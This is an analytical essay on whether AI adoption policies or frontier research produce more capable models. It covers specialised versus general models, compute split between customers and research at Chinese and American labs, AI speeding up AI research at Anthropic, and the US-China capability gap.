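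In medicine, too, a general model outperformed a specialised one. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 answered 90 per cent of a set of American medical licensing questions correctly after changes only to how it was prompted. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5 per cent. A similar prompting method worked for exams in law, accounting and engineering. In a 2025 test of legal research by the evaluation company Vals AI, ChatGPT was about as accurate as specialised legal products, though those products cited more authoritative sources.

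A small calculation shows why a specialised lead tends to be short. Suppose that sector data help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by h, and that the compute behind general models grows by a factor of g each year. A specialised model then keeps its lead for

t = ln h / ln g

years. If the data are worth a tenfold increase in compute and general models' compute quadruples every year, the lead lasts about 20 months. Even data worth a hundredfold increase would protect it for only about three years and four months. These numbers are invented, and a company can renew its lead by adding its data to the latest general model, as Google did in 2025 with MedGemma, a medical version of its general Gemma model.

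Knowledge in this arrangement flows mainly from general models to narrow ones. Some Chinese companies have moved in the same direction and stopped competing to build general models. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* describes how 01.AI gave up training new models to sell products based on DeepSeek's, and how Baichuan turned to medicine. MERICS attributes the wider turn to applications partly to the shortage of advanced chips, so these firms may have stopped because they lacked the resources to continue.

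Some methods developed for narrow tasks have carried over to general AI. In 2015, researchers working on image recognition at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory found that very deep networks train far better if each layer can pass its input straight on to the next. Language models now depend on these "residual connections". Two years later, Google researchers working on translation introduced the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. In both cases, researchers were looking for a better way to train networks, were free to change the design, and published what they found. A subsidy for installing finished translation software would not have paid for this research, although Google's translation business did give it a reason to employ such researchers.

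### Three theories of how generality arises

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known account of why general models eventually outperform specialized ones. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge of a problem into their systems and gain for a while, but then lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. For example, chess programs based on expert knowledge lost to programs that relied on massive search, and vision systems with hand-designed features lost to networks that learned their own. By this account, a ministry that pays engineers to write welding expertise into software gains only a temporary advantage.

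But Sutton objected to people writing their knowledge into a system. His argument does not rule out using factory data, which a general method can learn from like any other data. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect AI agents to learn mostly from their own interactions with the world, because human text can improve them only so much. If they are right, AI used in factories and laboratories could supply the experience that general models need next. The models would have to learn from that work, however, and many commercial products run on a model that does not change between releases.

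Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took a more favourable view of narrow systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that general ability could arise from a large collection of AI services rather than a single agent. Each service would have a limited task, but some would have to be able to develop new services for unfamiliar problems. On this view, an adoption programme could lead to general AI, but some products would contribute far more than others. A coding tool, for example, would contribute more than a weld inspector because it helps to create other services.

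The main objection is that separate services miss the gains a single model gets from learning many tasks together. A model trained on both law and accounting can handle a tax dispute that a model trained on only one of them could not. History so far supports the objection, since general models came first and companies then derived most of today's services from them. Drexler was more accurate about the automation of AI research, which laboratories now divide among many agents and tools.

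Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would turn narrow tools into agents even if their makers preferred tools. A tool gives advice and waits for a person to act, while an agent acts by itself. Agents are therefore faster and cheaper, and firms that use them should outcompete firms that keep people in the loop. Gwern also argued that a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more efficiently than one that passively receives examples.

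The economic half of Gwern's argument fits what vision companies now sell. SenseTime plans to move from charging for the amount of text and images its models process to charging for completed tasks, which rewards systems that finish the job. Adoption policy can add to this incentive, as AI Plus does by counting agents in its targets. But a system can be autonomous without being general, like a lift controller that runs without a person but can only operate lifts. The learning half of the argument matters more for general AI, and it depends on whether skills learned in one kind of work help in another.

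### Robots as a live test

Robotics is the best place to look for such help, since data from use should matter most for physical work. For *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), more than 30 robotics laboratories pooled over a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot, trained shared models on them, and compared the results with the methods each laboratory had developed for its own robots. Where a laboratory had little data, the shared model succeeded about 50 per cent more often on average. Where a laboratory already had plenty, only a much larger shared model helped. Data from one robot can therefore improve the performance of another, provided that the model is large enough to learn from it.

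Generalist AI, an American robotics company, pursued the same idea at far greater scale. It trained its GEN-0 model, announced in November 2025, on more than 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Training on more of this data made the model better at new handling tasks after a little further training, and the improvement followed a regular curve. This is the most encouraging result for a government that wants its factories to contribute to more general systems. However, the company chose the new tasks itself, and they all involved handling objects.

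General knowledge also helps robots. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, combined a model trained on web text and images with data from robots. It succeeded at about 62 per cent of tasks involving unfamiliar objects and settings, against 32 per cent for an earlier model without the web training. The developers kept using web data while training the model on robot skills, partly because training on narrow data alone can make a model lose general abilities it already had.

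Companies have begun to act as if physical work will improve their general models. SenseTime says that its investments in robotics and other new fields bring it real-world tasks, data and feedback that strengthen its multimodal models, but it gives no measurements. Korea's planned recordings of factory work could provide some. If models trained on them work in other plants with similar processes, that would be the same kind of gain Beraja and colleagues found in face recognition. To show a gain in general ability, developers would have to train the same model with and without the factory data and find that the data improved its performance on tasks far from the factory, such as housework or reasoning about space in a written problem.

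## Does serving customers fund or starve frontier research inside firms?

Serving a customer's request uses chips whether or not the developer learns anything from it. Several of China's leading developers discussed this problem openly in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit held by Tsinghua University and the model developer Zhipu. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research. But at Qwen, he said, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", according to ChinaTalk's abridged translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

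Yao Shunyu, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, described a different obstacle. He said Chinese teams prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable. They are confident they can master pretraining, the long first stage in which a general model learns from broad data, within months. Far fewer will take on long-term memory or continual learning, because nobody knows how to do them. Yao attributed this to a habit of chasing leaderboard rankings and to OpenAI's head start of about a year, not to customers.

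All the speakers had something to gain. Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and the moderator ended the panel by asking for more capital and compute for China's AGI industry, so a complaint about scarce chips was to be expected. Yao's remark about OpenAI, his former employer, deserves a little more weight. He thought commercialisation had somewhat weakened its capacity for innovation, but still named it as the company most likely to find the next new approach.

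Lin's word "delivery" is also ambiguous. It could mean running models for Alibaba Cloud's customers or training new models to a release schedule. Alibaba had published more than 300 Qwen models by September 2025, and Lin traced some of them to requests. Phone makers asked for a model between 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, because they found the smaller size too small and the larger too big. Friends in Korea and Pakistan asked for their own languages. Requests like these can use up a team's chips and time before anyone uses the new model.

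### What the spending figures show

Nobody outside Alibaba can check Lin's statement directly. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the largest American developers so far. The best available check on Chinese firms comes from the prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

In the first half of 2025 Zhipu had revenue of about 190 million yuan and spent about 1.6 billion on research and development, some seven-tenths of it on computing. That computing cost about six times Zhipu's revenue. It cost an even larger multiple of what Zhipu spent serving customers, which must have been less than revenue because the company made a gross profit. MiniMax also made a gross profit in the first nine months of 2025, on revenue of about 53 million dollars, and spent about 180 million on research and development.

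Serving customers was clearly not starving research at either company, but investors were paying for most of it. The comparison with Qwen is imperfect, because Zhipu mostly installed its models on clients' own machines, so the chips serving those clients never appeared in its accounts. Alibaba, by contrast, rents out computing on a huge scale. Lin may well have been right about his own team, but his description does not fit Chinese developers in general.

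On rough figures, the share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to running models for users rose from under a third in 2024 to nearly half in 2025, while the amount left for research grew from about 5 billion dollars to about 9 billion. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 7 billion dollars on compute, roughly 5 billion on research and development and 2 billion on running models for users. Epoch AI estimates that most of the research money went on experiments instead of the final training of released models. OpenAI has committed about 50 billion dollars to compute for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple the year before. That implies about 17 billion in 2025, when running models cost OpenAI about 8 billion.

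Over a year or more, then, demand and research spending have grown together. OpenAI was losing money throughout, so investors paid for part of this growth, and its customers gave them a reason to. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of frontier compute.

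The conflict between serving customers and doing research is much sharper within a single month, because a company cannot quickly get more chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described taking compute from research to meet a 2025 surge in demand for ChatGPT's image generator. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. According to Podcast Alpha's *Anthropic is Winning*, Anthropic's managers meet every day to divide compute between customers and research. The daily meetings suggest that the two compete constantly for the same chips, but they don't show which usually gets priority.

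Outsiders have little chance of finding out. Anthropic has begun to release its own figures on how it allocates compute, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But in autumn 2026 it dropped a planned outside check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before the evaluators had reached any conclusion.

### Firms that chose differently

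Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund. In 2024 he said he was putting research ahead of applications and had no immediate plan to raise outside capital. His team released the V3 model that December and R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. R1 attracted far more users than DeepSeek could handle, and in February the company stopped developers from adding money to their accounts for almost three weeks because it did not have enough servers.

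DeepSeek then published figures for one day's service at the end of that month. It was using about 1,800 of Nvidia's H800 chips on average, nearly as many as the 2,048 that had trained V3. Even a company that avoids chasing customers can therefore need nearly as many chips to serve them as it used for a major training run. At night, when fewer people were using the service, DeepSeek's engineers moved chips back to research and training.

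But DeepSeek could limit this load because it had published R1's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Tencent, Baidu and many others could therefore run R1 for their own users, bearing the cost and keeping the revenue. A laboratory with a rich backer can afford this, but one that depends on sales would be giving away its income. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and described it as three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Putting research first let DeepSeek follow its American rivals closely with far fewer chips, but DeepSeek did not overtake them.

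Baidu, the search company, unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, ahead of its large Chinese rivals. In 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, repeatedly urged the industry to compete over applications instead of models. By February 2025 Baidu had lost its early lead among Chinese chatbots. That month, after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu added R1 to its search engine, announced that Ernie would become free and promised to publish the weights of its next model. The focus on applications may not have caused Baidu to lose its lead. Baidu never stopped training Ernie, and Li may have praised applications because his rivals' models were already catching up.

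The start-up 01.AI, which turned to selling products based on DeepSeek's models, more clearly changed strategy for financial reasons. Its Yi-Lightning model ranked sixth on a popular public leaderboard in October 2024. Three months later it set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business, and some of its pretraining staff moved there. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, argued that only the largest companies could afford to keep training giant models. 01.AI's frontier programme had already become too expensive to continue, so customers did not draw the company away from it.

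Alibaba had both the ambition to build general AI and the money to try. In a September 2025 speech translated in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Eddie Wu described a three-year plan, already under way, to invest 380 billion yuan in AI infrastructure. Yet on 4 March 2026, less than eight weeks after AGI-Next, Lin announced that he was leaving Qwen. Bowen Yu, who led post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems), resigned the same day, as did other core members, including Binyuan Hui.

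The Qwen departures should not count as evidence for either side until one of the people involved gives a reason. EqualOcean lists the departures and quotes the farewell posts but gives no cause. Lin's complaint about delivery might suggest that commercial work drove the researchers out, but a reorganisation, offers from rivals or plans for a new company would explain the departures just as well.

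In 2019, OpenAI turned from a nonprofit into a "capped-profit" company, which could pay investors a limited return, and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Contrary Research quotes the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought that OpenAI had become more corporate now that it had so much money to repay. Yet OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and it remained one of the leading developers in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that commerce ends frontier research. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have built as a pure nonprofit, but it probably could not have paid for as many chips.

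Microsoft's record is harder to reconcile with the view that serving customers improves a firm's models. It had far more customers and money than OpenAI, but it built its Copilot assistants mainly on OpenAI's models and did not lead in general models. The contract between the two companies explains much of this, since it barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently until they agreed new terms in October 2025. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team the following month.

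Under the same contract, Microsoft was to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe leaked documents under which OpenAI could declare AGI only after its systems had generated 100 billion dollars in profit. They warn that such a threshold may reward delay and vagueness about what the models can do. Because the threshold depends on profit, a very capable model might not meet it if it sold badly.

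### When the product also builds the next model

Anthropic is the strongest example of customers speeding up frontier research, because much of its growth comes from a tool its own researchers use every day. Its engineers were using Claude Code, a coding agent, before Anthropic released it to the public in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before the launch. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

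Some of Anthropic's tests come closer to research. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked the model what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the result doesn't mean that the model has better judgement in general.

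Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa of the evaluation organisation METR tried to work out what it does mean, in a note that METR (2026) published in July. Suppose that research output depends on coding and other work in the form

output = codeᵝ × other¹⁻ᵝ,

where β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding. If code output rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, research output rises by Mᵝ. With β at one half and M at 8, it rises about 2.8 times.

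The answer depends heavily on how much of the extra code is useful. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If only three times as much code were useful, the same formula would give about 1.7. A commenter on Kwa's argument considered the case where code cannot replace other work. A researcher who used to spend half the day coding could then at most double research output, even if coding took no time, and would need at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise would mean that much of the code was wasted or that the assumption was wrong. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

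Surveys of researchers do not settle how much AI speeds up their work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, which the company expects is somewhat too high. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the wording of its questions, and because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the announcement of Mythos Preview, estimated the speed-up for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times.

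METR then looked at results instead of effort. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

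The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

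Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid speeding up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successors). Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks were also near the maximum, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

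The effect is recent. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's earlier explanation of Mythos Preview's jump in ability. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said AI had not helped significantly with them. METR likewise thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. On this account, AI became the main cause only during 2026. The change also had safety consequences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

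Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of their training compute were usually too high. This agrees with METR's finding on training compute, though both draw on Anthropic's data. Kaplan was also arguing that a measure of pretraining quality would be a poor basis for limiting AI development, and his case is stronger if much of the progress comes from outside pretraining.

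Firms spend most of their customers' money on chips, which can speed up algorithmic progress even if the final training run gets no larger. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and these used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Revenue can pay for more experiments and for chips to run research agents.

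However, neither METR nor Kaplan measured what customers contributed. METR's evidence is about AI that Anthropic's own staff use, which the company could have built without selling it. Sales certainly brought in money, and probably many reports of failures. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is quite good, but nobody has tested the further claim that selling AI speeds it up.

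### Which customers help

Zhipu's move into coding shows that users can give a company feedback as well as money. When Zhipu launched a chatbot in 2023, a dozen rivals already existed, and none attracted as many users as expected. After intense arguments at the start of 2025, Zhipu decided to bet on coding, its founder Tang Jie says in Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. In July it released GLM-4.5, which scored well on coding tests, but users then reported that it could not build a working version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single instruction.

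Tang's team responded by collecting a large number of real programming environments and training the model by trial and error inside them. The method works because a computer can check whether a program runs, so no person has to mark each attempt. Tang says the scores improved, though he doesn't compare the model with one trained without the users' complaints. Something similar happened at Qwen on a smaller scale. Users noticed that removing a person from a photograph slightly shifted everything else in the picture, and a later version fixed the fault. The fix improved photo editing, but it is hard to see how it would help a model reason.

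Yao's distinction between businesses and consumers explains why some customers push developers towards more capable models. If an engineer has ten tasks a day, the best model may complete eight or nine of them and a weaker one five or six, but the engineer doesn't know which will fail and has to check them all. Many American buyers will therefore pay 200 dollars a month for the best model when a lesser one costs 20 or 50. Most consumers use a chatbot as a better search engine and cannot tell that it has improved at advanced mathematics. Yao says that the number of people who use a consumer product each day is often unrelated to the model's intelligence, and sometimes falls as the model improves.

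By this reasoning, a subsidy for household chatbots would do little for general research apart from the money it brings in. Business use is more promising, but only if the buyer needs a smarter model. Yao also believes that deploying an existing model better can raise its returns tenfold or even a hundredfold. Hospitals and factories may have years of such gains ahead, and a company that specialises in installing models could deliver most of those gains without researching new models.

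Who holds the data also matters. Yao thinks a company like Tencent can learn from its own engineers' daily work, while a start-up has to buy examples from a few suppliers. When a client runs a model on its own machines, as most of Zhipu's clients did, the developer may see none of the failures. Wu argues that AI has advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and code because people have already put that knowledge into text. In other fields, he says, AI learns mostly from second-hand summaries, such as surveys of what car buyers want. He expects much stronger models once AI can learn from the raw data of the car itself. This is still a forecast, and his company, Alibaba, sells the cloud services that such data would need.

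China's target for software companies to use AI coding tools is the adoption measure closest to AI research, but even that may fall short. Lin said the enormous use of coding models he heard about from American companies had not yet appeared in China. Yao thinks Chinese coding start-ups have to sell abroad because businesses at home are less willing to pay. Government money could make up some of that difference if it goes to buyers who choose the most capable model rather than the cheapest approved one.

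Half a dozen famous companies are not enough to show how large these effects are. Each chose a strategy to suit its circumstances, so the strategy could be a result of success or failure as easily as a cause. DeepSeek could ignore customers because a hedge fund paid its bills, and 01.AI turned to them because it could not afford another giant model. Firms with the best models also attract the most customers, so revenue and capability would rise together even if revenue did nothing for research. The list also leaves out the many laboratories that put research first and ran out of money before they became known.

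A better test would use unexpected surges in demand. If a surge took chips away from research, the developer's next model should arrive later or improve less than its earlier record would suggest. The surges in demand for R1 in February 2025 and for OpenAI's image generator would be good first cases, but the companies would have to disclose which experiments they postponed.

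## Which strategy has gone with more capable models so far?

American developers have built every model at the world frontier since the start of 2023, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Between then and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The more capable models have therefore come from the United States, where private firms push the frontier, while China, whose government stresses applications, has followed fairly closely. It is much less clear that the two governments' priorities caused the American lead or kept the gap fairly small.

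### How to count a gap in months

Epoch AI measures how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. It takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. At the end of 2025 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored about 145. The best American score had passed that level in April, when OpenAI released o3, which scored about 147. The gap on 31 December was therefore about eight and a half months.

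A gap counted this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese laboratory releases a better model, then shrinks at once. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, adds that two models rarely have the same score, so the analyst has to match the follower with the leader's model just above it, which understates the gap, or just below it, which overstates the gap. scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's scores and compare the lines.

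Measuring the gap in months can also mislead when the leader speeds up. At the end of 2025 the best American model was almost nine points ahead of Qwen3-Max. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and most of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by eight points on average, but Epoch AI counts that as only four months. If the two gaps are comparable, the followers were still about as far behind in ability, but the leaders were covering that distance in half the time. Eight points in four months is 24 points a year, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch AI measured as the trend since September 2024.

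The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, a longer gap than the three to six months DeepSeek itself had estimated. Digital Today reports that the test covered nine benchmarks in five areas and found the model roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, so its odds were about three times as high. On a task that K2.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 76 per cent of the time.

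Public benchmarks may overstate some models' abilities because the questions can leak into training data. In a later evaluation, CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI had written and that had not leaked.

The newest figures come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In October 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on its index, ranking fourth in the world and three points behind the best American model, according to the Korean news report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic发布Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). If both scores come from the same version of the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to the best American model grew from three points to ten. The older Kimi K3 scored 57 in July and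 ranked third (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but scores from further apart are harder to compare because the company revises its tests.

Estimates of the gap swing in the same way. After Kimi K3's release in July, the newsletter Interconnects cut its estimate from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

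Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 per cent for October. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent in March, and compares this with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. That comparison seems to mix leaderboard results with exam-style benchmarks, so the size of the fall means little. Many leaderboards also use chess-style ratings, which have no natural zero. Ratings of 1,500 and 1,460 are 2.7 per cent apart, but adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the difference to 1.6 per cent without either model changing.

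The gap varies by subject too. In a joint assessment, British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found Kimi K3 well below the best American models at cyber tasks such as writing software exploits. Public comparisons may also understate the gap. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned, in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, that it might be widening because American companies keep many of their models unreleased. Tang has a company to fund, which may influence his view, but someone at a Chinese AI company seems unlikely to understate China's progress.

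### Money and chips

Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion on AI infrastructure over three years, as Chan notes, or roughly $18 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to $740 billion for 2026 alone, according to figures Fortune reported in October. That averages about ten times Alibaba's yearly rate per company. Some of Amazon's spending goes to warehouses, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

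Private investment is even more lopsided. In 2025 it was 285.9 billion dollars in the United States and 12.4 billion in China, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, which draws on the Stanford index. CIW adds that Chinese government funds put an estimated 184 billion dollars into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, and concludes that the two countries are considerably closer than they look. The state money narrows the gap but leaves it large. It averages about 8 billion a year over that period. Even if the funds had spent all of it in a single decade, adding 18 billion a year to China's private total would leave American investment about nine times as large.

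Chip figures are less complete. China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10 per cent in 2020 to 41 per cent in 2025, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95 per cent to under 60. These shares don't measure the size of the market or the quality of the chips. James (2026) reports in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* that GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June, runs on Huawei chips, so domestic hardware can at least support a good general model.

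### Causes other than Beijing's priorities

AI Plus can't have caused the longest gap that Epoch AI found between Chinese and American models. The policy began in August 2025, and that gap was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier. China's earlier enthusiasm for face recognition and other narrow systems may have contributed to the late start, but it can't explain why a gap remained two years later, when the country's best engineers were working on large models.

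Of the causes of the gap, export controls have the least to do with Beijing's own choices. Washington first restricted advanced chips in October 2022, but Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall just within the limits. Its disclosed sales to China over the next year came to more than 9 billion dollars, according to Allen's testimony to the US Congress. The United States restricted those chips too in October 2023. Chinese laboratories therefore trained some of their best early models on chips they had bought legally, and the controls probably took more than a year to have their full effect. This delay makes it less likely that the controls caused the 14-month gap of 2024, and more likely that they account for much of the gap now.

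Washington approved the sale of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip to China late in 2025, but in January 2026 Beijing told its agents to block imports. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in April that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, Eye on China reports. This Chinese policy does hold back Chinese frontier research, at least for now. But its aim is to build a domestic chip industry, and a government that cared only about AGI might do the same if it expected the US to cut off its chip supply again.

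That leaves chip production, which is harder to attribute to strategy. American and allied export controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips, so Chinese factories would make fewer advanced chips than Taiwan's whatever the government's strategy. According to MERICS, state support goes mainly to chips and the software frameworks used to build models, while models and applications get much less direct help. A preference for applications is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap in chip production.

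Chinese policy also explains only part of the difference in capital. The crackdown on technology companies frightened investors, and a different policy might have kept more of them. But no plausible policy would have created a venture market to match America's within a few years, so a large difference would have remained.

Chinese businesses were reluctant to pay for software before China had any AI plan, and its adoption policy is partly an attempt to fix this. Weak demand may therefore have led to the policy, so the fact that China has both an adoption policy and weaker models doesn't show that the policy held the models back.

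Europe's announced budgets lean towards computing centres for training, but its models have done worse than China's. France's Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1 had reached in January. This comparison doesn't show whether push policy works, because the European money came too late to affect that model. But it does suggest that a country's firms, capital and talent matter more than its stated AI strategy.

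I think export controls, scarce capital and a late start would have produced a gap of several months under almost any Chinese policy. The emphasis on applications seems to have added little to that gap, though no one knows how much.

### How followers keep pace with less

Since 2023, Chinese laboratories have not fallen behind at anything like the rate their much smaller budgets would suggest. Gan assumes that progress varies with the square root of research compute. On that assumption, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, and equal ideas and data, would move at about a third of the leader's pace and fall another eight months behind every year. The followers must therefore be getting something that the formula leaves out.

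Efficiency partly explains why Chinese models score close to American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and that OpenAI used about 16 times as many for GPT-5, released three months earlier. GPT-5 scored only five points more. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. American laboratories also use compute efficiently, since GPT-5 beat xAI's Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of its training compute. Most leading Chinese models reduce computation with a "mixture of experts", a network divided into parts, only a few of which process any given word. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but uses about 40 billion at a time, according to the Chinese report *中国大模型何时能达Fable级别？* (财联社, 2026).

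Open publication spreads such designs quickly. In late November 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which runs one group of layers several times to make the network deeper without adding parameters. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, had seen the same idea days earlier in a model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. A few days is too short for one team to have copied the other, so both were more likely drawing on the same published research, which is free for followers to use.

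The most disputed method is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than finding good answers by trial and error. American laboratories have accused Chinese firms of distilling their models without permission, which they regard as theft of intellectual property. Beijing has begun to worry about the distillation of Chinese models too. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes reports that China's commerce ministry discussed export controls on Chinese models and tougher criminal penalties for distilling them.

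Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at cyber tasks, as The Decoder suggests, plausibly because American models often refuse to write exploits and so provide few good answers to copy. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3 came from distillation, and a 2.8-trillion-parameter model needs a lot of original engineering whatever its training data.

A simple equation shows how much a follower depends on the leader. Let G be the gap in index points, g the yearly progress of the frontier, h the progress the follower would make each year unaided, and k the rate at which it absorbs what the leader has already done. The gap then changes at the rate

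dG/dt = g − h − kG,

and settles at G = (g − h)/k. The further behind the follower is, the more there is to copy, which is why the gap stops growing.

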